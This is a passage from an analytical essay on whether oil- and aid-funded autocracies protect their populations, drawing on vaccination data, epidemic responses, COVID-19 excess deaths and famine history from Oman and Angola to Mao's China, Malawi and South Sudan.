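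A further difficulty is that neglect can cause revolts. The Dhofar rebels fought partly because Said had kept the oil money from them, so his own policy helped create the threat. Eibl and Hertog reply that their threatened countries were following the same trends as the others before the threats arose, and that any earlier decline in services would make later improvement harder to detect. That is a reasonable defence of the statistics, but if rulers protect people only after neglect has driven them to revolt, many will die before the policy changes. In Equatorial Guinea, neglect has not led to a mass revolt. Macías killed or drove out much of the educated elite, and Obiang kept political activity illegal until 1991 and went on arresting opponents afterwards, so few people were left who could safely organise one.

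The study also does not test whether oil-funded rulers who face no revolt provide less than rulers without oil. Eibl and Hertog expect that they do, but acknowledge that their research design cannot establish it. They show that threatened oil states improved more than expected, but unthreatened oil states could still do worse than tax-funded autocracies, the same, or better. Equatorial Guinea's failure to keep up with its poorer neighbours suggests they do worse, but it is a single country with an exceptionally destructive past. Obiang's government may have become more neglectful because it no longer needed tax revenue, or it might have been just as neglectful if it had relied on taxing cocoa and coffee.

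### Services that outlasted the revolt

Oman's leftist movements had virtually disappeared by the end of the 1970s, but the clinics stayed open and the government kept extending its services. Most of the fall in child mortality from 1980 onwards came after the opponents who had frightened the monarchy had died, gone into exile or started working for it. The government still gets most of its revenue from oil and gas.

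Eibl and Hertog suggest that welfare is hard to withdraw once people have it, because cuts would give opponents something to rally around. If so, rulers still had a survival motive to provide welfare after the rebels were gone, since people might revolt if they lost their clinics. That motive would weaken if rulers no longer had to fear a revolt, which is why writers on AI-funded states disagree about whether AI would remove that fear. Habit and professional pride may also have played a part, since the thousands of employees in a health ministry have their own reasons to keep it going.

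Progress has slowed since. Oman's under-five mortality fell only from 11.7 deaths per 1,000 births in 2010 to 10.3 in 2024. Saudi Arabia had a higher rate than Oman in 2000 (21.9 versus 16.5), but UN IGME now estimates Saudi Arabia's rate at 6.0.

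## What vaccination and epidemic records show

A vaccination programme costs little, but it works only if health workers keep the vaccines cold, find every infant and bring each child back for later doses. Autocracies seemed to manage this better than democracies in the 1980s and 1990s. Gauri and Khaleghian (2002), in *Immunization in Developing Countries*, compared coverage with the measles vaccine and the combined diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine across low- and middle-income countries in those decades. After adjusting for other differences between countries, they found lower coverage in democracies than in autocracies, though not among low-income countries.

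Gauri and Khaleghian's tentative explanation is that senior health officials tend to favour vaccination and have more freedom to act in autocracies. Voters seldom campaign for vaccines, so officials who don't need voters' approval may find it easier to fund vaccination. Governments also faced pressure from abroad. In the 1980s the WHO and UNICEF urged every country to vaccinate 80% of its infants by 1990, and Gauri and Khaleghian found that global policy and contact with international agencies had the largest effects on vaccination programmes. Autocrats may therefore have vaccinated children because their officials and foreign donors wanted it, even if they had little motive of their own.

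If fear of infection were driving policy, vaccination coverage should have risen after outbreaks of diphtheria, pertussis or measles, but it did not. Ministers could easily vaccinate their own children against all three diseases, though, so they had little to fear from an outbreak among the poor.

Part of the autocratic advantage may also come from exaggeration, because most coverage figures start as reports from officials who have targets to meet. The United Arab Emirates reported giving three DTP doses to 142% of its infants in 2014, according to WHO and UNICEF's *United Arab Emirates* (2026). The agencies rejected that figure and estimated 99%, but smaller exaggerations are harder to spot.

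Later researchers have paid more attention to money than to regime type. *Health spending and vaccination coverage in low-income countries* (Castillo-Zunino, Keskinocak and colleagues, 2021) found that government health spending predicted coverage among 24 low-income countries, but GDP per person and total health aid did not. In the countries where DTP coverage averaged more than 90%, government health spending grew by 30 cents per person each year from 2000 to 2016, while in the others it shrank by 16 cents. Coverage in the first group averaged 94%, compared with 85% in the richer lower-middle-income countries. A sample of 24 is too small to rule out a moderate effect of income, and governments that spend more on health may also run their clinics better.

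In a wider range of countries, income matters more. *Exploring trends and determinants of basic childhood vaccination coverage* (Lanza-León, Cantarero-Prieto and Pascual-Sáez, 2024) found that coverage in 94 countries from 1980 to 2020 was most strongly associated with GDP per person and the share of births attended by skilled health staff. The sample includes Oman, Saudi Arabia and the UAE but omits Angola, Chad, Equatorial Guinea, Nigeria and Venezuela. Leaving out oil states with poor coverage would tend to exaggerate the link between national income and vaccination.

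### Coverage in oil states

Oil states rank near both the top and the bottom of the world in the share of infants who received all three DTP doses, as the table shows. The figures come from different years, so small gaps mean little.

| Country | Infants given three DTP doses | Year |
|---|---:|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 98% | 2025 |
| Oman, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait | over 90% | early 2020s |
| Rwanda | nearly all | 2018 |
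| World | 85% | 2025 |
| Equatorial Guinea | at most 84% | 2025 |
| Chad | about 71% | 2025 |
| Nigeria | about 60% | early 2020s |
| Venezuela | about 55% | 2021 |
| Angola | 52% | 2025 |

UNICEF's *Global childhood immunization coverage inches forward despite conflict and hesitancy* (2026) puts worldwide coverage with a first dose of measles vaccine at 84%. Preventing measles outbreaks takes about 95% coverage.

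The Gulf states' record suggests that rulers who don't depend on taxpayers still vaccinate people. Coverage in Oman is high enough that *Timely vaccination with valid doses in a high coverage country, Oman* (KP, Al-Rawahi and colleagues, 2025) could focus on whether children received their doses on time. The UAE's figure is less certain because it rests on government reports that no recent household survey has checked. WHO and UNICEF recommend such a survey.

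Rwanda reached nearly the same coverage with an income of only $780 per person, according to Connecticut Public's *When Countries Get Wealthier, Kids Can Lose Out On Vaccines*. Rwanda had a great deal of help from Gavi, an international partnership that buys vaccines for poor countries. Foreign aid is also a rent in Mahdavy's sense, so Rwanda's autocratic government depended partly on unearned income too. But donors, unlike companies buying crude oil, usually want evidence that children received the vaccines.

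Chad's government accepted conditions of that kind on its oil in return for World Bank support for an export pipeline. A 1999 law reserved most of the country's oil royalties for health, education and other development. Oil began to flow in 2003, and within three years the government, under attack from rebels, had changed the law to let it spend more on security. The World Bank withdrew in 2008. Vaccination has improved in Chad, though with heavy support from donors. Trading Economics' *Chad* gives DTP coverage of 68% in 2024, and Gavi's *Strong progress in lower-income countries underscores need for sustained investment in immunisation* (2026) reports a further rise of three percentage points in 2025.

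Government reports in Equatorial Guinea have often understated vaccination coverage. The government reported that 57% of infants received a first DTP dose in 2014, while a household survey found 77%, according to WHO and UNICEF (2026). The government's figure for the number of infants changed abruptly from year to year. If that figure was too high, as the government's population count may also have been, dividing vaccinations by it would give too low a percentage. But the country did run out of the combined vaccine for four months in 2015 and of tuberculosis vaccine for two months in 2025.

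Oil revenue does not reliably lead governments to introduce newer vaccines. By 2018 Libya had introduced vaccines against both rotavirus and pneumococcal disease, according to UNICEF's *Immunization Financing in MENA Middle-Income Countries* (2018), but Algeria still lacked the rotavirus vaccine, Iraq lacked the pneumococcal vaccine and Iran lacked both. Egypt and Tunisia, which depend much less on oil, also lacked both.

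### Why Angola vaccinates so few children

Angola's government reported three-dose DTP coverage of 67% in 2025, but WHO and UNICEF's *Angola* (2026) puts it at 52%. The lower figure relies on a household survey in which 63% of children due for vaccination in 2022 had received a first dose and 41% a third, according to vaccination cards and parents' memories. Because parents often forget later doses, the agencies used the cards alone to estimate how many children who started the series had finished it. The cards recorded a first dose for 41% of children and a third for 31%, a completion rate of about 76%. Applying that rate to the 63% gives 48%, 15 points below the government's figure for 2022. The agencies' estimate for 2025 is also 15 points below the government's, so they assume that official reports overstate coverage by as much as they did in 2022.

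Angola's government reported that measles vaccination coverage jumped from 69% to 93% in a single year. WHO and UNICEF did not accept this increase and estimated coverage at 71%. Angola had outbreaks of measles, polio and cholera in 2025, according to WHO (2026).

The loss of donor support explains only part of this. Connecticut Public reported in 2019 that Gavi began phasing out its help once a country's income had exceeded $1,580 per person for three years. National income includes oil revenue, so an oil state can cross the threshold and then have to buy its own vaccines while its clinics are still weak. Gavi made an exception for Nigeria and extended its support until 2028.

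Vaccination coverage in Angola was only 55% in 2017, the year before the country had to start paying for its own vaccines. Coverage rose to 64% in 2018, then fell to 48% by 2022. The end of Gavi's support may have contributed to that fall, although the COVID-19 pandemic also drew staff and money away from routine vaccination.

Sam Agbo, former head of UNICEF's child survival work in Angola, told Connecticut Public that the country's leaders did not fully fund vaccination. Agbo blamed corruption, debt and financial mismanagement, and said that "primary health care is not sexy" to people who would rather build hospitals. Equatorial Guinea's government also preferred construction.

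Oil revenue is also unreliable. In 2015, after the oil price had roughly halved, Angola's vaccination programme ran out of stock nationwide for a month because it lacked money. Estimated tuberculosis vaccine coverage fell from 72% in 2014 to 40% in 2016, though DTP coverage hardly changed.

### Smallpox campaigns under the Spanish crown and the Soviet Union

Autocracies have sometimes organised vaccination far beyond their capitals. In November 1803, five years after Edward Jenner published his discovery in England, King Charles IV of Spain sent the physician Francisco Javier de Balmis to take smallpox vaccine to the Spanish colonies. The vaccine contained live cowpox virus, which was unlikely to survive the Atlantic crossing in a vial, so Balmis took 22 orphan boys to carry it. Every nine or ten days, the doctors vaccinated two of them with fluid from the previous pair's blisters, which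 kept the virus alive until the ship reached the Caribbean.

Balmis went on to Mexico and the Philippines and returned to Spain in 1806, while his deputy, José Salvany, took the vaccine through South America. Together they probably vaccinated a few hundred thousand people for free, and they set up local boards to continue the work. In some places, including Puerto Rico and Cuba, others had introduced the vaccine before Balmis arrived.

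The crown had selfish reasons to pay for the Balmis expedition. Smallpox had killed members of the royal family, and in the colonies it killed Indigenous people who paid tribute to the king and worked in the silver mines. Much of Spain's income from silver was a rent, but a colonial silver mine needed far more workers than a modern oil field does. The expedition therefore fits the revenue and manpower motives better than the idea that rulers protect people they don't need. Balmis also bought three enslaved girls in Cuba to carry the virus and later sold them, which suggests that concern for the carriers' welfare was limited.

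The Soviet Union had a stronger motive to stop contagion. It ended the continuous spread of smallpox at home in 1936, but travellers kept bringing the disease back from Asia. In 1958 its deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed that the WHO eradicate smallpox worldwide, after which countries could stop vaccinating against it. In the winter of 1959–60, an artist returned to Moscow from India with smallpox and started an outbreak of several dozen cases. The authorities vaccinated millions of people in the city within weeks.

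Over the next two decades the Soviet Union donated about 1.4 billion doses of smallpox vaccine, far more than any other country. Prestige was part of the motive, since the Soviet Union had just returned to the WHO after years of boycotting it. Democracies also contributed to the campaign. The American epidemiologist D. A. Henderson led the WHO's intensified programme from 1967, and India's elected governments managed much of the hardest work. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

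The Soviet government also hid a smallpox outbreak from the WHO. In 1971 ten people caught the disease in Aralsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, and three died before local health workers contained it. The government was developing smallpox as a weapon while also giving away vaccine, and a retired Soviet general later attributed the outbreak to a weapons test.

### Venezuela after the oil price fell

Under Hugo Chávez, president from 1999 to 2013, Venezuela used oil revenue to open free neighbourhood clinics, many staffed by Cuban doctors. This was the kind of mass co-optation that rentier theorists describe. The price of oil fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to about $30 in early 2016, and the country's output also fell after years of poor management.

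Diphtheria returned to Venezuela in 2016 and measles in 2017, both starting in the mining state of Bolívar. By the end of 2019 the country had confirmed about 7,000 measles cases, with around 80 deaths, and about 1,700 diphtheria cases, with more than 250 deaths. Measles also spread to Brazil, which lost its measles-free status in 2019.

The government was short of money, but it also chose what to cut. It kept paying foreign bondholders until late 2017 while slashing imports, including medicine. Vaccines would have cost a tiny fraction of those payments. Buying more vaccine would not have been enough, though, because hyperinflation made health workers' wages almost worthless and many of them emigrated. American financial sanctions began in August 2017, after both outbreaks had started, so they cannot have caused the initial failure, although oil sanctions in 2019 further reduced government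 revenue.

Venezuela's government also suppressed bad news. In May 2017 the health ministry released figures showing that infant deaths had risen by 30% in 2016 and maternal deaths by 65%. President Nicolás Maduro dismissed the minister within days.

Vaccination can also collapse where governments do not depend on oil revenue. Diphtheria returned across the former Soviet Union in the 1990s, with more than 150,000 cases and about 5,000 deaths, including in countries with little oil or gas. The sudden loss of revenue and administrative control probably mattered more than the source of the revenue. But depending on oil makes such a loss more likely, because the price of oil can halve within a year and a government that collects few taxes cannot easily replace the income.

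### Migrant workers in the Gulf during COVID-19

COVID-19 was a better test than measles of whether rulers protect others to avoid infection themselves, because at first even rulers had no vaccine. The Gulf states were an especially useful test because migrant workers there cannot vote, pay little or no income tax and can be deported if they cause trouble.

Before COVID-19 vaccines arrived, Gulf governments often tried to keep infected migrants away from everyone else rather than protect migrants from infection. In March 2020 Qatar sealed off part of Doha's Industrial Area, where many workers shared crowded rooms. Antibody surveys later showed that more than half of the country's manual workers had caught the virus by autumn. Most were young, so few died. In Kuwait, Alahmad and colleagues (2021) found that deaths in 2020 rose proportionally much more among migrants than among citizens.

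Saudi Arabia offered free COVID-19 treatment to everyone in the country, including people there illegally. This made sense for a government that feared contagion, because people who expect a bill or an arrest will hide their symptoms. But the government also deported thousands of Ethiopian migrants early in the pandemic and held others in crowded, filthy detention centres. Fear of contagion alone therefore does not determine whether a ruler treats potential carriers or removes them.

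The Gulf states vaccinated migrants in large numbers. The UAE made vaccines free for all residents and by the end of 2021 reported giving two doses to about 90% of them. Foreigners made up about 90% of the population, so even if every citizen had been vaccinated, that figure would mean about 89% of foreigners had been too. The exact share is uncertain because many workers had left and nobody knew precisely how many remained. But the UAE could not have reached anything close to 90% coverage without vaccinating most of its foreign workers.

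In Kuwait, many foreigners had to wait while citizens at lower medical risk were vaccinated. This fits the contagion motive, which should weaken once citizens can protect themselves. The government still extended the programme to foreigners during 2021, perhaps partly because the vaccines did not reliably block infection.

Gulf governments had economic reasons to vaccinate migrants as well as a fear of infection. Their economies depend on migrants, and they wanted to reopen building sites, airports and hotels. Dubai was preparing for a world's fair and Qatar for the 2022 football World Cup. The economic motive would weaken if machines could do the migrants' work, but we cannot tell from the record how many workers the Gulf states would then have vaccinated.

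Competent administration also helped. *Cross-country evidence on the role of national governance in boosting COVID-19 vaccination* (Aida and Shoji, 2022) compared 167 countries, adjusting for income, population and earlier COVID-19 cases. Countries that scored one standard deviation higher on a governance index started vaccinating about nine days earlier. By the end of July 2021, they had given 12 more doses per 100 people, when the average was 46.

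Aida and Shoji take this as a sign that democracies had an advantage, but the index combines public accountability with political stability, control of corruption and government effectiveness. Effectiveness had the strongest association with vaccination, and autocracies can also have effective governments. They also excluded countries that produced vaccines, including China and Cuba, two autocracies that vaccinated most of their people.

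### China's unvaccinated elderly

China isn't a rentier state, but its COVID-19 response shows that a tax-funded autocracy may overlook older people. Its vaccination campaign initially concentrated on adults aged 18 to 59, partly because the makers of Chinese vaccines had little trial data on older people. In November 2022, shortly before China abandoned its zero-COVID policy of suppressing every outbreak, only about 66% of people over 80 had received two doses and 40% a booster.

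The Chinese authorities had a warning from Hong Kong, where an outbreak in early 2022 killed about 9,000 people, most of them elderly and many unvaccinated. China still did not make vaccination compulsory for old people, although it had confined the residents of whole cities to their homes. It also did not approve the more effective foreign mRNA vaccines for general use on the mainland.

After restrictions ended in December 2022, China's government reported about 60,000 COVID-19 deaths in hospitals over five weeks. Xiao and colleagues (2023) used university obituaries and internet search data to estimate that 1.87 million more people than usual died in December and January, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 4.4 million. Even the low end of that range is more than ten times the hospital figure, though the estimate covers a longer period and includes deaths outside hospitals.

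Olson's model predicts this neglect of pensioners, but zero-COVID does not fit the model. For nearly three years, China accepted large economic losses to contain a virus that mostly killed the old. Its leaders had staked their reputation on preventing outbreaks, which probably gave them a strong survival motive to contain the virus but made vaccinating the elderly seem less urgent. They lifted the restrictions soon after street protests in several cities, when the policy was also failing to contain the virus.

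### Denial and false death figures

Some rulers publicly denied that their countries had an epidemic. Turkmenistan, an autocracy funded largely by natural gas, never reported a case of COVID-19, but in July 2021 it made vaccination compulsory for nearly all adults. Its leaders evidently feared the disease despite denying its presence, which is consistent with the contagion motive.

Tanzania's president, John Magufuli, stopped publishing Covid-19 case numbers in 2020 and disparaged the vaccines. After he died in March 2021, officially of heart disease, his successor reversed the policy and began vaccinating people that July. Tanzania's government relied mainly on taxes, but neither its need for revenue nor the danger to senior officials changed Magufuli's mind. North Korea, which needs its people's labour, turned down about three million vaccine doses in 2021. When it first admitted to an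 outbreak in 2022, it reported 74 deaths among almost 4.8 million people with fever, an implausibly low death rate for an almost entirely unvaccinated population.

Because official figures are unreliable, researchers often use excess deaths, the number above what they would expect from previous years. This count includes deaths that officials attributed to other causes and deaths due to overloaded hospitals. The WHO estimated 14.9 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021, compared with 5.4 million reported COVID-19 deaths.

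In some autocracies the gap between excess deaths and official COVID-19 deaths was far larger. Karlinsky and Kobak (2021) found that excess deaths were roughly 50 times the official count in Nicaragua, about 30 times in Uzbekistan and 14 times in Belarus. A country with few tests will miss many cases, so a large gap doesn't prove deliberate fraud. But Neumayer and Plümper (2022) found that autocracies' apparent success in limiting COVID-19 deaths largely disappeared in excess-death data. Aida and Shoji cite evidence that autocracies controlled the virus better early on, but also evidence that they manipulated their death figures.

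Jain, Clarke and Beaney (2022) found that more democratic countries had lower excess mortality. The comparison relies on countries that register deaths well enough to measure the excess. It leaves out China and most of Africa, which publish too little data, but includes Russia and other post-Soviet countries, many of which had very high excess mortality. Death rates also varied widely among democracies. Peru had one of the worst in the world, while New Zealand had almost no excess deaths in the first two years of the pandemic.

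## What famine records show

Hunger almost never spreads to the elite, so fear of contagion gives rulers little reason to prevent famines. A ruler who feeds starving villagers probably wants their taxes, labour or support, or simply wants them to live.

### Elections and a free press

The best-known claim about politics and famine comes from the Indian economist Amartya Sen. In *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), he wrote that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. India is his main example. It had famines under British rule as late as 1943, when two to three million people died in Bengal, but no comparable famine after independence in 1947, despite several severe crop failures.

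Sen (1996), in *Freedom Favors Development*, gives two reasons why democracy helps prevent famine. Rulers never starve, so a famine hurts them only if voters and opposition parties can hold them responsible. Newspapers also report the first signs of hunger, which officials in a dictatorship tend to hide even from their superiors. As the famine of 1958–61 approached its peak, China's leaders believed they had 100 million tonnes more grain than they did, because local officials had competed to report good harvests.

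Sen also compares four African countries in the early 1980s. Food production fell by 38% in Zimbabwe and 17% in Botswana, which both held elections, but by only 11 or 12% in Sudan and Ethiopia. Only Sudan and Ethiopia had major famines. But in 1984, Zimbabwe's army cut off food supplies to drought-stricken Matabeleland South, where the government was fighting dissidents.

A famine rarely threatens more than 5 to 10% of a population, so the victims' own votes would seldom decide an election. But Sen argues that news and public debate make other voters angry about the deaths. He accepts that this works less well for minorities the majority dislikes.

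### When letting people starve wins support

In *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid* (2007, published in a journal in 2009), Plümper and Neumayer ask when a government that only wants to stay in power would do nothing about a famine. Relief always costs somebody. If the government buys grain at home, food prices rise in the rest of the country, and if it creates jobs for the hungry, taxpayers fund them.

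Suppose a famine threatens 8% of voters. If the government does nothing, it loses 6 points of support from them and 2 from other voters who are shocked, for a total of 8. If it provides relief, bread becomes more expensive and it loses 9 points, so it does nothing. But if newspapers print photographs of starving children, the loss among other voters might grow from 2 points to 5. The government would then lose 11 points by doing nothing, so it would provide relief.

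Free grain from abroad can also change whether a government relieves a famine, because relief then doesn't raise anyone's prices or taxes. Oil money should have a similar effect, although Plümper and Neumayer don't discuss it. A government that can import grain with oil dollars doesn't need to tax the rest of the country to feed the hungry. Oil money would then make famine relief politically easier, but it would also remove the revenue motive for providing it.

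An autocrat can instead compensate the few landowners and merchants whose support he needs and leave everyone else to starve, as in selectorate theory. Plümper and Neumayer therefore expected some deadly famines in democracies, but fewer deaths than in autocracies. They tested this on 130 developing countries from 1972 to 2000. The data contain only 35 famines with recorded deaths, and 23 of those killed fewer than 1,000 people. The bottom row of the table is calculated from Plümper and Neumayer's averages.

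| | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Famines with recorded deaths | 9 | 26 |
| Average deaths | 43,000 | 82,000 |
| Deadliest famine | Sudan 1988: 250,000 | Bangladesh 1974: 1.5 million |
| Average without the deadliest | about 17,000 | about 25,000 |

Slightly less than a third of the countries were democracies, and they had about a quarter of the deadly famines, so democracies were only a little less likely to have one. But after adjusting for income, civil war, population and the share of people affected, Plümper and Neumayer found that more democratic countries had significantly fewer famine deaths.

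Their result for food aid bears more directly on unearned income, because donated grain is a kind of rent. Where a famine affected a large share of the population, more food aid was associated with fewer deaths under both kinds of government, but the association was about four times as strong in democracies. In North Korea in the 1990s, much of the donated food went to officials and soldiers, while the government cut off whole regions it considered unimportant to its survival. The regression excludes North Korea because data on other variables were missing, so the result does not depend on that extreme case.

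Other tests of Sen's thesis have produced conflicting results. Sutter (2011), in *State Legitimacy and Famines in Sub-Saharan Africa*, describes a 2011 study by Francesco Burchi that supported Sen, and work by the political scientist Olivier Rubin that found no robust link between regime type and famine. Burchi covered about a hundred countries up to 2006 and also found fewer deaths under less corrupt and more effective governments, in both autocracies and democracies. But his death counts came mostly from the database that Plümper and Neumayer used, so his study and theirs are not independent confirmations of Sen's thesis.

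### Bihar, Malawi and Niger

Rubin and other critics point to three famines, or near-famines, under elected governments. The first followed a drought in 1966 in Bihar, an Indian state of about 50 million people. *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention* (Myhrvold-Hanssen, 2003) cites one survey in which average food intake in several areas fell from 2,200 calories a day to nearly 1,200. Labourers in the worst-hit areas ate about a third less than farmers with land to cultivate. Plümper and Neumayer infer between 50,000 and 175,000 deaths from official death registers, which suggest 1 extra death per 1,000 people in 1966 and 3.5 per 1,000 in 1967.

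Bihar's government refused to declare a famine before the 1967 election, which it lost, and its successor declared one that April. The national government eventually sent about half the grain Bihar had requested, most of it American food aid. The election therefore seems to have delayed the response at first, but it also brought in a government willing to admit the problem. Some demographers think the death registers are too poor to show whether excess mortality was large. Even the highest estimate of deaths in Bihar is a small fraction of the toll in Bengal in 1943. Bihar is therefore stronger evidence against the claim that democracies have no famines than against the claim that they have smaller ones.

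Malawi's 2002 famine is more relevant here because aid paid for over 40% of the government's budget. *The Malawi 2002 Famine* (Rubin, 2008) describes the elected government as corrupt but not indifferent. Floods cut the maize harvest by about 30% in early 2001, and by August the agriculture minister had warned donors of the coming crisis and asked for food. But the country's grain reserve was empty. Donors had advised Malawi to shrink it, and politically connected people allegedly bought much of the grain cheaply and resold it at a large profit. Donors who were angry about corruption and overspending then withheld money, including $47 million from the IMF.

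In 1992, Malawi survived a much worse harvest without a famine under the autocrat Hastings Banda. Donors sent 234,000 tonnes of cereals that year, compared with 48,000 tonnes in 2002. Rubin concludes that dependence on donors blocked the effect democracy might otherwise have had, because Malawians could not vote against the IMF or the European Union as they could against their president.

Nobody knows how many people died. The famine researcher Stephen Devereux first suggested 1,000 to 3,000 excess deaths, then helped produce a more conservative estimate of 300 to 500. In 2007 he and a colleague scaled up local surveys to estimate 46,000 to 85,000 hunger-related deaths. That estimate is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because some of those people might have died in an ordinary year.

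In Niger in 2005, the elected president, Mamadou Tandja, denied that there was a famine and told the BBC that his people looked well fed. A doctor told The Independent that the government had sold food through a complicated loan scheme instead of giving it away. Rubin (2009), in *The Niger Famine*, calls the crisis a famine and blames high food prices relative to incomes and a late, inadequate response.

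Reza, Tomczyk and colleagues (2008) surveyed 4,003 households for *Retrospective determination of whether famine existed in Niger, 2005* and found 0.4 deaths per 10,000 people a day. The usual threshold for famine is 1, and the worst region reached 0.7. About 23% of those caring for young children had resorted to desperate measures such as selling land, and the researchers think foreign relief may have prevented a famine. Humanitarian Practice Network's *Niger 2005* argues that nobody had enough data to justify calling the crisis a famine. Niger is therefore good evidence that an elected government can neglect hungry people, but it only weakly supports the claim that this neglect caused mass death.

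Alex de Waal's *Famine in the Dark* (World Peace Foundation, 2025) compares famines with V-Dem's scores for freedom of expression and finds that most large famines struck where governments censored heavily. The famines that Sen's critics cite in freer countries killed fewer than 100,000 people each, except the one in southern Sudan in 1988. De Waal also finds that nearly all the states that had famines despite above-average scores had collapsed, lacked the capacity to act or were starving a minority. These explanations are reasonable, but they limit the protection that Sen's thesis implies, since a large share of the world's hungriest people live in weak states or belong to unpopular minorities.

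A broader count of famines can make democracies look far worse. Sutter counted 126 famines in 36 African countries from 1980 to 2005, 32 of them in democracies. But the democracies on the list include apartheid South Africa, where most people could not vote, and Somalia in 1992, when it had no functioning central government. Botswana appears twice, even though Sen treats it as a success. A list this broad probably includes many food shortages that killed few people.

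### How grain quotas turned bad harvests into famines

Sen's thesis is about who can remove a government, but the Soviet and Chinese famines are also evidence about how a government's source of revenue affects whether it protects people. Both states relied largely on what they took from peasants. They paid collective farms low prices for grain, fed the cities with it and exported some to pay for industrial machinery. Olson's argument about revenue implies that they had a strong reason to keep peasants alive, but their demand for grain was one of the main causes of the deaths.

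China's grain harvest fell by about 15% in 1959, from 200 to 170 million tonnes. The state still increased its grain purchases from about 59 to 67 million tonnes. It sold some of this back to villages and exported about 4 million tonnes. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959–1961* (2015), by the economists Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared, found that rural areas kept enough food on average to avoid a severe famine if it had been evenly distributed. But regions that grew more grain per person had higher death rates, which was not the case in normal years.

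Meng, Qian and Yared attribute this to how the government set its grain quotas. Officials decided in advance how much to take, based on the expected harvest, and took a larger share from more productive regions. They did not adjust the quotas properly when harvests fell short.

In this invented example, two counties have equal populations and each person needs 200 kilograms of grain a year. Harvests are 20% below what planners expected.

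| Kilograms per person | Fertile county | Poor county |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected harvest | 500 | 260 |
| Quota | 280 | 40 |
| Food the plan would leave | 220 | 220 |
| Actual harvest | 400 | 208 |
| Food left after the quota | 120 | 168 |

People in the fertile county grew almost twice as much as those in the poor one but had less to eat. Together the counties produced 50 percent more than they needed. The state could have left everyone 200 kilograms by reducing its total take from 320 to 208, but the cities, the army or the export trade would have received less.

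Olson's bandit behaves differently because he takes a share of what people produce, so a bad harvest reduces his revenue too. If the state had taken its planned 56% of the fertile county's actual harvest, it would have collected 224 kilograms and left 176. With a fixed quota, the peasants bear the whole loss, and the government loses revenue only once people are too weak to farm or have died. A government can therefore depend heavily on people's output and still have little immediate reason to protect them.

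Politics prevented a quick correction of Mao's economic policies. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised them in the summer of 1959, Mao dismissed him and campaigned against others who shared his doubts. Local officials then had good reason to report large harvests and accuse peasants of hiding grain. Sen notes that Mao admitted in 1962 that without democracy the leadership could not know what was happening below it. Estimates of the rural death toll range from 16.5 million to 45 million.

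The Soviet famine of 1932–33 killed roughly six to eight million people. The government reduced some quotas and eventually released some grain, but it exported more than a million tonnes in each of those years. In January 1933 it forbade peasants to leave Ukraine and the largely Ukrainian Kuban region to look for food. Andrei Markevich, Natalya Naumenko and Nancy Qian, in *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932–33*, found that Ukraine had grown enough food in 1932 to avoid a famine. Deaths rose with the share of ethnic Ukrainians in a region's population, even outside Ukraine, because the state took more grain from those regions. Unlike in China, a region's death rate had little to do with how productive it was. The state took so much grain because it needed it, but political hostility helps explain why it took more from Ukrainian regions.

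Oil might have saved lives in both countries, since a government that can sell oil abroad has less reason to export its people's food. But North Korea shows that a government running a command economy may let people starve even when it does not want their grain. Soviet subsidies ended around 1990, and many factories stopped working. The industrial northeast suffered especially badly in the famine that followed, which killed an estimated 600,000 to 3.5 million people. The government's need for manpower, which should have protected workers there, had probably weakened once their factories had no fuel or raw materials.

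### Granaries under the Qing dynasty

The emperors of China's Qing dynasty also lived mostly on taxes from farming, but in the eighteenth century they used part of their wealth to prevent famines. Officials bought grain when it was cheap after the harvest, then sold or lent it when food ran short. By the end of the century, public granaries held about three million tonnes. When drought struck the area around Beijing in 1743, officials fed well over a million people for months. The historian Pierre-Étienne Will, who reconstructed that campaign in *Bureaucracy and Famine in Eighteenth-Century China*, judged it a considerable success.

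The Qing government had no elections or free press, but it had partial substitutes for both. Local officials regularly reported grain prices to the emperor, who could check them against other officials' reports and notice a shortage early. Hungry peasants could also rebel, which gave him a reason to feed them. Unlike Mao's government in 1959, the Qing often postponed or cancelled taxes in counties that had lost their harvest, so its need for revenue did less to worsen shortages.

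The granaries began to decline in the 1790s, when the government was spending heavily to suppress rebellions and had less money for restocking. Some officials sold the grain or let it rot. The population had also grown enormously. When drought hit northern China in 1876, the state could no longer organise relief on the earlier scale, and about ten million people died over the next three years.

The decline fits de Waal's argument that lasting protection requires an "anti-famine contract", which Rubin describes as a right to relief that people can force their government to honour. An emperor might choose to fill the granaries, but nobody could vote him out if he didn't. Malawi did have elections, and even a constitutional commitment to equal access to food, but it lacked the grain and the money.

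### Oil in South Sudan and diamonds in Botswana

South Sudan is the clearest modern example of famine under a government that lives on oil. It became independent in 2011, and a civil war began in December 2013. In February 2017 the government and UN agencies declared a famine in two counties of Unity, an oil-producing state. About 100,000 people there were starving. UN experts reported soon afterwards that the government got about 97% of its known revenue from oil and was spending at least half its budget on security.

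The government failed to send food, and its troops and allied militias had looted cattle, burned crops and driven farmers from their land in an area that supported the opposition. Officials also obstructed aid workers. Plümper and Neumayer's theory predicts little relief in such a war, because a government can't expect much support from people it is fighting. Foreign aid helped end the famine by June 2017. Francesco Checchi and colleagues (2018) estimated that the war had caused about 383,000 excess deaths by April 2018, roughly half of them violent.

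Hunger has remained severe since then. In 2020 international experts concluded that a famine was probably occurring in part of Pibor county, but the government disputed this. In 2024 a broken pipeline in neighbouring Sudan halted most of South Sudan's oil exports, and many public employees went unpaid for months. Fighting spread again in 2025. Late that year the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), the international system for grading food crises, projected that about 7.5 million people, more than half the population, would face crisis levels of hunger or worse between April and July 2026. The projection put about 28,000 of them in the most extreme category.

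Oil income probably contributed to South Sudan's record by paying for the war and giving both sides more to fight over. But governments without much oil have also starved their opponents, as Ethiopia's did in Tigray from 2020 to 2022. And South Sudan has been one of the poorest countries in the world since independence, with few roads and clinics. Its record shows that oil income doesn't make a government feed its people, but we can't tell whether its leaders would have behaved better if they had depended on taxes.

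Botswana, whose government got about half its revenue from diamonds in the mid-1980s, was much more successful at protecting its people. A drought from 1982 to 1987 destroyed most of its crops. The government paid tens of thousands of people to work on local projects such as roads and dams, so that they could buy food, and gave free food to more than half the population. Health workers regularly weighed young children to find out where malnutrition was rising. The country avoided a famine, with donors supplying some of the food.

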